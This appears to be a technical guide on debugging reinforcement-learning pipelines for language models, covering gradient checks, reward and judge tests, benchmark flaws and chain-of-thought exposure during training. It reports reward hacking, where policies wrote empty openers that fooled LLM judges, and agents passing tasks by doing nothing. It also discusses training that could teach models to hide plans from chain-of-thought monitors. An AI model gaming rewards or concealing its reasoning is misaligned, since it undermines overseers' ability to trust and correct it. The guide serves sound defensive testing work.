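Testing on a random model requires a reward that already varies across its gibberish outputs. One option is the share of even token ids (the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary) among the 8 tokens of a rollout. About half of all ids are even, so the average reward starts near 0.5. The standard deviation across rollouts is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, and all eight rollouts in a group get the same reward less than once in 20,000 groups. The average should approach 1 during training.

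The policy can get a high score without learning what an even number is, by favouring a few even tokens it happened to sample. But the score will rise only if the advantages reach the right tokens with the right sign and the new weights reach the sampler.

A few details make the test more reliable:

- The sampler should never pick the end token. If that token's id is even, the policy could score 1 by stopping at once.
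- A vocabulary of 1,000 tokens speeds up learning and does no harm, because this reward never reads the text.
- The pass mark can be strict. The average over 64 random rollouts has a standard error of about 0.02, so a score of 0.9 can't be luck.

A harder version rewards even token ids after one prompt and odd token ids after another. A policy that ignores the prompt gets an average reward of 0.5, however much it favours even tokens. A random model may take longer to learn this version, especially if the chat format ends both prompts with the same few tokens.

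### A gradient worked out by hand

A rising reward shows that the update points roughly the right way, but its size may still be wrong. The size can be checked exactly for the earlier policy, which writes A or B with equal probability and earns a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. The expected reward is p, the probability of A. Its derivative with respect to A's *logit*, or raw score, is p(1 − p) = 0.25, so increasing the logit by 0.001 increases the expected reward by about 0.00025.

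Correct GRPO code will not return 0.25, however. Suppose the program samples four rollouts and subtracts the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation. The gradient on A's logit depends on how many of the four rollouts are A:

| Rollouts that are A | Probability | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 2/16 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 8/16 | 0.1875 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.25 |

The average is 0.1875, three quarters of the true gradient. Each rollout's own reward is part of the group mean, so subtracting the mean cancels a quarter of the gradient. With G rollouts, the average is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. A *leave-one-out* baseline, which uses the mean of the other rollouts' rewards, removes this factor and gives 0.25 on average.

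With two possible outputs and four rollouts per group, there are only 16 possible groups. A unit test can therefore run all 16 through the real loss code and average the gradients, without random sampling. The average should be 0.1875. A sign error gives −0.1875. If the code shuffles the advantages independently of the rollouts, the gradient averages to zero.

The expected average depends on the algorithm. Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, raises it to about 0.404. If the code computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in the denominator instead of G, the average is 0.350. Researchers can use this test to find out which version their library uses.

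The factor of (G − 1)/G shrinks the whole reward gradient equally but not the KL penalty, so it isn't equivalent to a slightly lower learning rate. With groups of four and no division by the standard deviation, the effective KL coefficient is a third larger than β.

### Runs with a known direction

On the tiny random model, researchers can also predict what will happen when they change the reward in certain ways.

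With a **negated reward**, where the program multiplies the even-token reward by −1, the share of even ids should fall towards 0. The log needs to include that share, because the negated reward rises as the share falls. If the share rises with both the normal and the negated reward, something other than the reward's sign is driving it. For example, the code may take an absolute value somewhere.

With a **constant reward** of 1 for every rollout, all advantages are zero and the weights should not change. This test requires switching off the KL penalty, weight decay and any bonus for randomness. It also requires a new optimizer, because Adam keeps moving the weights for a while after the gradient reaches zero. If the weights do change, the code may be using the raw reward in place of the advantage. Its effect averages out over many batches, but each batch still pushes the policy in a random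 direction. A reward of 1 is better than 0.1, which a computer can't store exactly. Rounding errors in the mean could leave tiny advantages, and Adam can turn those into full-sized steps.

If a researcher starts with a policy identical to the reference model, adds random noise to its weights and trains it with zero reward and a KL penalty, the policy should move back towards the reference. The noise is necessary because an exact copy has no divergence to reduce. The best measure of progress is the exact KL divergence at each position, computed from the probabilities of all tokens. The estimate in the training log isn't enough, because it can be accurate even when the penalty does nothing.

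### KL penalties with the wrong gradient

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) reports this kind of fault in several open-source projects and papers. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's outputs, where π is the policy's probability and π_ref the reference model's. There are too many possible outputs to compute this average exactly, so training code estimates it from sampled tokens. Many programs then differentiate the estimate and use the result as the gradient of the KL penalty. That derivative leaves out how changing the weights affects which tokens the policy samples.

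How much this matters depends on the estimate. Suppose the policy writes A with probability 0.8 and B with 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. With r for the ratio π/π_ref, the average gradients on A's logit are:

| What the code differentiates | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| the exact KL divergence | 0.222 |
| log r | 0 |
| log r + 1/r − 1 | 0.300 |
| (log r)² / 2 | 0.222 |

The plain estimate, log r, is an unbiased estimate of the divergence, so the logged values look right. But its gradient averages zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the penalty only adds noise to training. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs and four samples per update, Tang and Munos found that the divergence rose over time, probably because the noise made the policy drift. The run with zero reward would reveal this problem.

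A team testing whether KL penalties reduce some unwanted behaviour would then try larger and larger values of β, see no benefit, and conclude that such penalties don't work.

The estimate in the third row is popular because it varies less from sample to sample, and the published pseudocode for GRPO uses it. Its average gradient is that of a different divergence, with the policy and the reference swapped. This still pulls the policy back to the reference, so the code passes the zero-reward run. The error appears only when there is a reward as well. With the correct penalty, the best policy is

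```
π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(reward(y)/β) / (a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1)
```

For two outputs with a reference of 0.5 each, a reward of 1 for A and β = 0.5, the policy should end up writing A with probability 0.88. With the swapped penalty, it ends up at 0.81. This difference makes the task a good test for the swapped penalty, but the baseline must be leave-one-out, as it was in the simulations of Tang and Munos, and the code must not divide by the standard deviation. If the baseline were the ordinary mean of four rollouts, the reward gradient would be a quarter too small, so correct code would stop at 0.82 and appear to have the swapped penalty.

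Unlike the others, the squared estimate in the last row is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its derivative is correct on average.

The swap often makes little difference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, and the correct and swapped penalties gave similar results, probably because the policy stayed close to the reference. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two policies starting far apart. In that experiment, the correct gradient reduced the divergence, while the swapped one made little progress. Tang and Munos call the swap a bug, although they mention another group that discusses it as a design choice. Either way, a paper should state which divergence its code penalized.

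Even the correct gradient for each token is only part of the gradient for the whole response, because each token also changes the context for later ones. In the imitation experiment, Tang and Munos reduced the divergence faster when they accounted for this. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives another unbiased estimate of the gradient for language models.

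### Which tokens count in the loss

In an agent's rollout, only part of the text comes from the policy. A web agent's rollout, for example, also contains the pages that its browser returned. The training code needs a *mask*, a list with a 1 for every token that counts in the loss and a 0 for every other token. Verma warns that a model that trains on a tool's output learns to invent the output instead of calling the tool, while the loss falls smoothly. He recommends checking the following before training:

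- The mask is as long as the list of tokens.
- It contains at least one 1.
- All tool results, user messages and system messages have 0.
- The policy's own tool calls have 1.

He also suggests printing one rollout with its mask and reading it, which takes about thirty seconds.

The check that the mask contains at least one 1 comes from a bug in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. TRL's option to train only on the assistant's text relies on markers in the chat template, the file that sets the format of a conversation, and Qwen3.5's template doesn't contain them. According to Verma, some versions of TRL stop with an error, while in others the mask is all zeros and the model learns nothing useful. Adding the markers to the template fixes this. An empty mask would be even harder to notice in GRPO, where a loss of zero is normal, but the gradient norm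 would be zero too.

Even when the mask is correct, the code can combine it with the loss incorrectly. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, computes one probability ratio for the whole rollout instead of one per token. Verma describes a TRL issue in which some loss settings copied this ratio to every token in the mask, which multiplied each advantage by the number of tokens. A rollout of 1,000 tokens would then count a hundred times as much as one of 10 tokens with the same advantage. A unit test with two rollouts of equal advantage but different lengths would catch this error.

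The mask can also be off by one position. To test for this, a researcher can compute the loss on a hand-written rollout with a non-zero advantage and check its gradient with respect to the logits at each position. If the prompt has three tokens and the response has two, the logits at position 3 predict the fourth token, which is the first token of the response. The gradients should be non-zero at positions 3 and 4 and exactly zero at positions 1, 2 and 5. If the non-zero gradients are at positions 4 and 5, the code is matching each token with the wrong prediction. This error could go unnoticed in the even-token task, because the faulty update would still make even tokens more likely.

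### Training on one batch over and over

A common check in supervised learning is to train on a single batch until the model memorizes it. The same check works in RL if the program stores one group of rollouts, with their advantages and original probabilities, and keeps updating on it without sampling again. The updates should make the tokens in good rollouts more likely and the tokens in bad rollouts less likely.

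GRPO's clip even gives the loss a known end point. Suppose four rollouts have advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1, the clip is at 20% and there is no KL penalty. The good rollouts stop contributing once their ratios reach 1.2, and the bad ones once theirs fall to 0.8. The objective can then be no higher than

```
(1.2 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.2
```

The loss should start at 0 and level off near −0.2. If it goes well below that, the clip isn't working. If it barely moves, the learning rate may be too low, or the gradients may not be reaching the optimizer. The rollouts should differ from the first token on, because the policy can't make the same token both more and less likely in the same context.

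This test doesn't use the sampler after the first batch, so it helps locate faults the way Jones's probes do. If the policy can memorize a batch but makes no progress on the even-token task, the program may not be copying the new weights to the sampling engine.

### When another program supplies the answer

A second, independent program can provide the expected result when nobody can work it out by hand, as with the score a 7-billion-parameter model should reach after training. For example, Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reimplemented OpenAI's early code for training language models on human preferences, and its learning curves closely matched those of the original.

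Such a comparison overturned the results of several papers that had proposed *mixed-policy* methods, which blend RL with supervised training on example solutions. The papers had reported that these methods beat the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by RL. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech et al., 2026) traced much of the reported advantage to two bugs in the software used to train the baselines.

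The more serious bug affected gradient accumulation in DeepSpeed, a library that reduces the memory needed for training. If the optimizer ran on the CPU to save memory, DeepSpeed passed on only the gradients from the first part of the batch, or *micro-batch*, and silently dropped the rest. The bug dated from September 2024. The other bug, in the training library OpenRLHF, was the familiar mistake of averaging micro-batches without accounting for their token counts.

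Limozin and colleagues repeated the supervised training of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each fix. The average benchmark score rose from 48.3 to 49.1 with the averaging fix, 53.4 with the DeepSpeed fix, and 54.0 with both. The same training in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, gave 53.8, close enough to the score with both fixes to be strong evidence that the two bugs explain the gap.

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug weakened only the baselines. Once corrected, supervised fine-tuning followed by RL scored 57.0 on mathematics, against 53.2 for the best mixed-policy method. On a Llama model, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5.

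One paper's baseline was weak because it used a learning rate ten times lower than the others, not because of a bug. Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm the exact training setup behind two of the methods, and they didn't test whether mixed-policy training would help after proper fine-tuning.

A tiny model would have been enough to catch the DeepSpeed bug. In GRPO, the test is to put all the non-zero advantages into the second micro-batch and check that the weights change. With the bug, they would stay the same. The test would have to run the optimizer on the CPU, because the bug doesn't occur otherwise. A smoke test should therefore use the target run's memory settings, even when the tiny model doesn't need them.

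### Adding one unknown at a time

Matthew Rahtz used simple tasks in a similar way when he rebuilt OpenAI and DeepMind's preference-learning system. In the original, people compare pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from their choices, and the policy trains on the reward model's scores. If the agent fails, the fault may be in the comparisons, the reward model or the policy's training.

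Rahtz's code repository, *learning from human preferences*, lists three milestones. The agent first learned to move a dot to the middle of a simple environment, then to play Pong. Both tasks used synthetic preferences, which a program generates in place of a person. Rahtz used human preferences only for the third milestone, training an agent to stay alongside other cars in the racing game Enduro.

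With synthetic preferences, the researcher knows which clip should win each comparison, so human error can't explain a failure. The dot task also removes most of the difficulty of learning the game. Rahtz had already seen the rest of the system work by the time people supplied the preferences.

Starting with tasks that have known answers also saves time. According to a summary of *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, training runs took hours, and unstable results may require several runs of the same task. A team that wants to train a language model on human judgements of honesty could start by replacing those judgements with a program that always picks the response with more even-numbered token ids.

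### What automatic diagnosis finds

Some faults leave recognizable signs in the training data, and a program can look for them during the run. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool that records rewards, actions, weights and other values, and prints a warning when, for example, the agent keeps repeating the same action or its outputs change too much between two updates.

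Bouchoucha and colleagues tested RLExplorer on 12 faults in programs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and it correctly diagnosed 10. It missed a neural network that lacked some of its activation functions and a program that computed discounted rewards incorrectly. RLExplorer doesn't check discounting because it has many valid formulas. Using the tool made runs about 16% slower on average.

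Bouchoucha and colleagues also asked 15 people with RL experience to find five faults planted in a small program. The participants found an average of 0.87 faults in 15 minutes without the tool, and 3.13 in another 10 minutes with it. Six of them found nothing without it, even though the locations of the faults were marked. The study probably overstates the tool's benefit, because everyone used it second, after already reading the program for 15 minutes. Still, it shows how hard these faults are to find by reading the code.

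RLExplorer can also raise false alarms, and the evaluation couldn't measure how often. Its default thresholds come from trials on ordinary RL tasks, and most of the Stack Overflow programs balanced a pole on a cart. Someone who trains language models would have to choose new thresholds and write new checks, such as one for the share of groups in which all rewards are equal.

A probe task can expose errors like the missed discounting fault. A general tool has no information about which formula the developer meant to use, but the developer can work out the right values for a two-step episode in a minute.

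## Checking the reward code before it trains anything

The tests so far use toy rewards, such as the share of even token ids, and never call the real experiment's reward code. A researcher can test that code without training anything. It turns text into a number, so the researcher can write the text by hand, decide what it should score, and compare that with the score the code returns. This takes seconds for a rule-based checker and a few minutes for one that is itself a language model.

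### Eight responses with known scores

Suppose the question is "What is the probability that a fair coin lands heads?" and the reference answer is 1/2. The prompt asks for the final answer inside a `\boxed{}` command, a common convention in mathematics training. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

| Response | Example | Score | Likely fault if the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
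| Correct answer | `\boxed{1/2}` | 1 | The code finds no answer or uses the wrong reference |
| Correct answer in another format | `\boxed{0.5}` | 1 | The code compares strings, not values |
| Wrong answer | `\boxed{1/3}` | 0 | The code only checks the format |
| Empty response | no text at all | 0 | The code matches the empty string |
| Truncated response | some working that mentions 1/2, then `\boxed{` | 0 | The code falls back on a number from the working |
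| Prompt copied back | the question and its instructions | 0 | The code reads an example answer in the prompt |
| Several answers at once | `\boxed{1/3}` and `\boxed{1/2}` | 0 | The code accepts any match |
| Long nonsense | 10,000 random tokens | 0 | The code times out and returns a bad default |

The empty response needs its own row because a badly written checker might test whether the response occurs in the reference. An empty response always passes this test, since Python treats the empty string as a substring of every string.

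Some of these scores depend on the researcher's judgment, such as whether to grade the last of several answers, or whether to accept a response that gives the right answer and then rambles until it hits the length limit. The researcher has to decide these cases to write the test, and can then report the decisions in the paper.

The test should call the reward code the way the trainer does. Trainers usually pass a whole batch at once, so all eight responses should go in together, in mixed order and with at least two different reference answers. Otherwise the test would miss code that pairs each response with the next question's reference. Starting from token ids is also better than starting from text, because the decoded text may still contain the end-of-text marker, which can break a string comparison.

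If the reward code catches its own errors and returns 0, a crash looks like a wrong answer. Logging a reason with every zero (wrong, no answer found, truncated, error) solves this. It would also show whether a flat reward, like the one in Verma's first run, comes from the task or the extractor.

Many rewards add up several parts, for instance 1 for a right answer, 0.2 for the right format and a small penalty for length. Each part needs its own test cases, and so does the ranking of answers by total reward. If a well-formatted wrong answer scores higher than a badly formatted right one, the policy may learn the format first and then stop improving.

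### Getting the answer out of the text

Verma recommends three steps for checking an answer. The prompt tells the model to put its answer in a fixed place, such as a box. The extractor returns nothing if the box is missing or malformed, and never searches the rest of the text for a substitute. A mathematics library then compares the values, so that 1/2 counts as equal to 0.5. The obvious alternative, taking the last number in the response, works for "the total is 42" but returns 60 from "she spent 42 of her 60 dollars" when the answer is 42.

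Verma's extractor rejects any response that doesn't contain exactly one box. It also counts opening and closing braces. A simple pattern that stops at the first closing brace would extract only `\frac{1` from `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, so the row for other formats should include at least one fraction written with `\frac`.

In one of Verma's own evaluations, a fallback made the model look broken. The model, a Qwen3, used up its limit of 512 tokens on reasoning before giving a boxed answer, so the code picked an intermediate number from the working. Verma turned the reasoning mode off, raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, accepted only boxed answers and ran the untrained model through the same script. The trained model scored 90.5% and the untrained one 89.5%. With 200 questions, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the training had no measurable effect.

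A strict extractor finds answers in fewer responses than the fallback does, and the difference shows how many responses are truncated or malformed. The fallback had looked better because it found an answer in nearly every response.

Comparing answers by value also produces errors. Verma uses a library called math-verify. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this library on VerifyBench, a set of responses that people have marked as right or wrong. It agreed with the human marks 67% of the time, while the best language model reached 96%. VerifyBench also includes multiple-choice and text answers, which a mathematics library may handle badly, so math-verify probably does better than 67% on purely numerical tasks. But a team that trains on mixed data would also get the errors on multiple-choice and text answers.

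In an evaluation, code that rejects correct answers lowers the score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found unstated assumptions about answer formats caused a 5.3% underestimate. In training, the same fault also changes the policy. If the code rejects fractions, the policy learns to write decimals, and the reward rises even though the policy hasn't improved at mathematics.

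### A solution that must pass and an agent that must fail

In agent tasks, the reward often depends on what the policy did to a database or a set of files, so fixed texts aren't enough to test the reward code. Researchers can use two scripted agents instead. One carries out a known *reference solution* and must earn full reward on every task. The other, a *do-nothing agent*, ends the episode immediately and must earn no reward.

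The do-nothing agent would have exposed a flaw in τ-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty responses passes these tasks, although it never looks up the ticket or the rules. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

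Used as a training reward, this would give a policy 0.38 per task for staying silent. A policy that starts below that level could earn more by giving up than by trying. A researcher running an alignment experiment might then wrongly report that training made the agent more cautious or more willing to refuse forbidden requests. The reward for an impossible task should at least require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer why it can't make the change.

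Zhu and colleagues checked ten widely used agent benchmarks. Seven had evaluations that could mark a failed task as a success or the reverse, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts. An agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, without solving a single task. Developers can use the same kind of evaluation code as a reward in training.

A reference solution usually fails because something is wrong with the task, such as a missing package, an incorrect reference answer or a web service that refuses too many requests. Running the solution twice in a row without rebuilding the environment is a useful check. If the second run fails, the first probably left something behind. If the do-nothing agent passes right after the reference solution, the environment still contains the solution's results.

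KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU routines, had a related fault. According to Zhu and colleagues, it left the correct results in GPU memory, where an agent's program could read them. They also warn against test inputs for which a wrong program can give the right output. For example, relu returns 0 for every negative number, so a program that always returns 0 passes any test that uses only negative inputs. Incomplete tests of this kind made KernelBench overestimate agents' success by 31 percentage points.

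Other scripted agents could look for such faults by returning a constant, listing every possible answer, or searching the disk and memory for the reference. The remaining errors are harder to expose with a script because the wrong solutions look reasonable. Earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues found that incorrect repairs could pass the tests on 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real software.

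### What a small error rate does to training

A few percent may sound harmless, but most rollouts are wrong when the task is hard. Suppose the policy answers 5% of questions correctly, and the checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 rollouts:

```
 50 right  × 0.90 =  45 rewarded
950 wrong  × 0.02 =  19 rewarded
wrong share of the rewarded rollouts = 19 / 64 = 30%
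```

In general, if p is the policy's accuracy, m the share of right answers the checker rejects and f the share of wrong answers it accepts, the wrong share is

```
f(1 − p) / ( f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p )
```

The same checker therefore does very differently on easy and hard tasks:

| Policy's accuracy | Rewarded rollouts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 69% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |

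When the model answers correctly 5% of the time, a checker that never rejected right answers would only lower the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 30% to 28%. Accepting 0.2% of wrong answers instead of 2% would lower that share to 4%. A strict checker is therefore better on hard tasks, even if it rejects some right answers.

Whether the errors ruin the training depends on how random they are. The average reward with this checker is

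```
f + (1 − m − f)·p  =  0.02 + 0.88·p
```

If every wrong answer has the same 2% chance of acceptance, this average still rises with accuracy, only 12% more slowly than with a perfect checker (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). Training is noisier, but the policy can raise its reward only by getting more answers right.

A checker may reject 98% of the wrong answers a policy writes at the start of training. If the 2% it accepts are all of one kind, such as responses that list several answers, the policy can earn full reward on every question by learning to write only such responses. The checker would then accept all of the policy's wrong answers.

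Reading rewarded rollouts is a quick way to find such errors. In the example, twenty rewarded rollouts would contain six wrong ones on average, and the chance of seeing none is below one in a thousand. Twenty rollouts picked from the whole batch would include a wrongly rewarded one only about a third of the time.

Researchers can also estimate, without marking anything by hand, how often the checker accepts wrong answers. They score each correct response against the reference answer to a different question, leaving out pairs whose answers are equal, so any reward is an error. If the checker accepts none of 150 such responses, its error rate on them is below 2% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.2% takes about 1,500 responses with none accepted. The policy's wrong answers are usually closer to the right ones than these mismatched answers are, so the checker may accept them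 more often.

### Judges that accept a colon

For many tasks, no simple rule can compare a response with the reference answer, so developers use a language model as the checker. This *judge* typically receives the question, the policy's response and the reference answer, and outputs yes or no. Its errors can be very systematic.

Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the divergence from the reference model rose sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding.

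They then tried ten such responses on a range of judges, with questions from five test sets in mathematics and general reasoning. Four were a space, a full stop, a comma and a colon, three were English openings, and three were the word "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every "yes" from a judge is an error. The table gives each judge's error rate averaged over all responses and test sets, its highest error rate for any one response on any one test set, and its accuracy on VerifyBench.

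| Judge | Average error | Highest error | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, yet Qwen's average error on the ten empty phrases is more than four times as high. A good score on a benchmark for judges therefore doesn't show that a judge is safe to train against. These models are old and newer ones may do better, but anyone can repeat the test on their own judge in minutes.

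The judge's errors also explain the collapse. Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 90.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Even if the judge never rejected a right answer, a policy would have to solve more than 90% of the problems to get as much reward by answering them properly.

Some of the obvious remedies are unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues let the judges reason before deciding and took the majority of five verdicts, the average error of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but that of the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt worked better in mathematics, reducing the larger model's average error from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on the harder MATH set. On NaturalReasoning, a general reasoning set where the judge often needs the question, the error fell only from 62.3%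 to 50.1%.

Training the judge helped most. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled them all as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data had an average error of 0.1% and an accuracy of 94.5% on VerifyBench. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the added examples.

A list of ten phrases can't cover everything. Zhao and colleagues searched for text similar to the phrases they already had and found that GPT-4o accepted "mental process" on 16.1% of GSM8K questions. A policy in training tries far more variants than any test list contains, and some exploits require a capable model. It therefore makes sense to add a simple rule that rejects any response without an answer in the required place before it reaches the judge. The tiny random model also helps here by supplying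 thousands of nonsense rollouts that the judge should reject.

### The reversed sign at OpenAI in 2019

Even when the checker scores every response correctly, the program can still reverse the score before the update. This happened at OpenAI when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy tone (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019). The scores came from a reward model trained on people's choices of the best of four continuations. The policy had 774 million parameters, according to OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

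While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this alone would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The policy therefore learned to write, in fluent English, the continuations that people liked least. Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent.

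The training ran while the researchers slept, so they noticed the problem only when it had finished. They describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They suggest that letting any labeler halt the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented this.

The published account doesn't show the code, and its description is puzzling at first. A reversed KL penalty should push the policy away from natural language. The account makes sense if "the reward" means the total, including the penalty, so that the bug reversed the KL term twice:

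```
intended total                     r − β·KL
whole total reversed              −r + β·KL     (incoherent text)
KL term reversed a second time    −r − β·KL     (fluent, unpleasant text)
```

Here r is the reward model's score. If the third line is the objective, the earlier formula for the best policy contains exp(−r/β) instead of exp(r/β). The reference model still keeps the text fluent, but the exponential now favours whatever people rated lowest.

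Several common checks would have missed this bug. All the parameters changed, and the loss was presumably finite. The KL penalty still worked as intended, so the KL divergence would have looked normal, and a run with zero reward and only the penalty would have passed. The reward curve might have revealed the bug, but only if the log recorded the score before the reversal.

Testing the reward model on a cheerful and an offensive continuation might not have helped either. The bug affected both the reward and the KL term, so it was probably in the code that combines them, which runs after the reward model. The test has to check the total that goes into the advantage. With a made-up score of r = 1, a divergence of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the total should be 0.95. The second line above gives −0.95 and the third −1.05, so one assertion detects the bug and shows which terms have the wrong sign. A direction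 test like the even-token task would also have caught it if it used the same code to combine the terms.

OpenAI's project also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24. This rule bypasses the reward model, so a test of the ordinary path doesn't cover it, and it would need its own row in the table. The value matters too, because if the reward model can give scores below −1, the policy can avoid them by leaving out the full stop.

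### Keeping hidden reasoning out of the reward

Many models now write a *chain of thought* before they answer. Safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, training may teach the policy to omit incriminating plans from it while still pursuing them. Some developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward code's input. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 in December to make clear that it still did not train on the chain of thought.

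Later disclosures show that intending to keep chains of thought (CoT) from the reward code is not enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, lists three cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Anthropic disclosed the largest in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos Preview. By Redwood's account, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward code, and the same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed far fewer in Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4 was also affected, apparently because it was unclear within Anthropic whether avoiding such exposure was a goal.

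OpenAI had a similar problem when language models that graded rollouts for several of its models could see the chain of thought. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found the error after building a system that detects such exposure and running it on past training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's report on the error.

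A test for this can run before training. The researcher takes a finished rollout, changes only the hidden reasoning and scores it again. The score must stay the same. Redwood Research proposes doing this automatically on a random sample of rollouts. Three replacements are particularly useful:

- no reasoning at all;
- reasoning that openly plans to cheat, followed by the original answer;
- reasoning that contains the right answer, followed by a wrong one.

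The last replacement also catches an extractor that takes numbers from the reasoning. If the reward penalizes length, the replacements need the same number of tokens as the original, because otherwise the score changes for a legitimate reason. A length penalty that counts reasoning tokens puts pressure on the reasoning, and a paper about chains of thought should mention it.

With a rule-based checker, the scores should match exactly. A language-model judge may give different verdicts on identical input, so the researcher first has to measure how often that happens. Small increases above that baseline are hard to detect. For example, distinguishing a 4% rate of disagreement from a 3% baseline takes about 5,000 comparisons of each kind.

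A more sensitive test is to put a unique made-up word in the reasoning and search for it in everything the reward code passes to the judge. If the word is there, the reasoning has leaked, whether or not it affected the score. This takes one rollout per environment, and every environment needs it. According to a passage quoted in a comment on Redwood's post, the larger error was limited to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments, so a check of the programming tasks alone would have missed it.

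Redwood also suggests that someone read 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of all inputs contain reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 examples does is about 1 in 4,000. That chance rises to 22% if 1.5% of inputs contain reasoning, and to 99% if 0.01% do, which is the upper limit Redwood gives for the smaller Opus 4.6 error. The person reading the examples also has to know that the input shouldn't contain reasoning. Redwood guesses that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours of work, and that a reliable process for checking new environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It stresses that this is speculation about how Anthropic works.

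It is much harder to tell afterwards whether an exposure did damage. OpenAI compared graders that had the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found no clear difference in their scores. A measure of how well the chain of thought reveals misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that nothing important changed, but points out that rare effects could have escaped notice. If the policy mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be about 15 rollouts in a million for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The comparison of graders couldn't detect such a small difference, but in a very large run those penalties might be enough to teach the policy not to mention such wishes.

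Alignment experiments on concealment need this test even more than commercial training does. If a paper claims that rewarding only the final answer led a model to hide its reasoning, an accidental leak would be a much simpler explanation. Passing the test rules out the leak, but training on answers alone can still change the reasoning. Redwood mentions experiments where this happened, and notes that some models do part of their thinking in the answer itself, which the reward code is supposed to read.

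## Running a short training on a small pretrained model

A sanity run uses a real task and the experiment's own reward code, so a failure to learn is now evidence of a problem. If a pretrained model solves 40% of the training problems at the start and still solves 40% after 200 steps, something is wrong with the code, the settings or the numerical precision.

Much of the practical advice below comes from Verma. His numbers are one practitioner's record, and another setup may well give different ones.

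### Choosing the run and predicting its result

The small model should come from the same family as the target model, so that the sanity run uses the same tokenizer, chat format and architecture code. Within that family, the best choice is usually the smallest model that already solves part of the task.

To check that the task suits the model, Verma scores one batch of groups before training and sorts them into all wrong, all right and mixed. If most are all wrong, the model needs easier problems or some supervised training first. If most are all right, it needs harder problems. The run needs a good share of mixed groups, but an extractor that misses some right answers also produces them, so it's worth reading a few.

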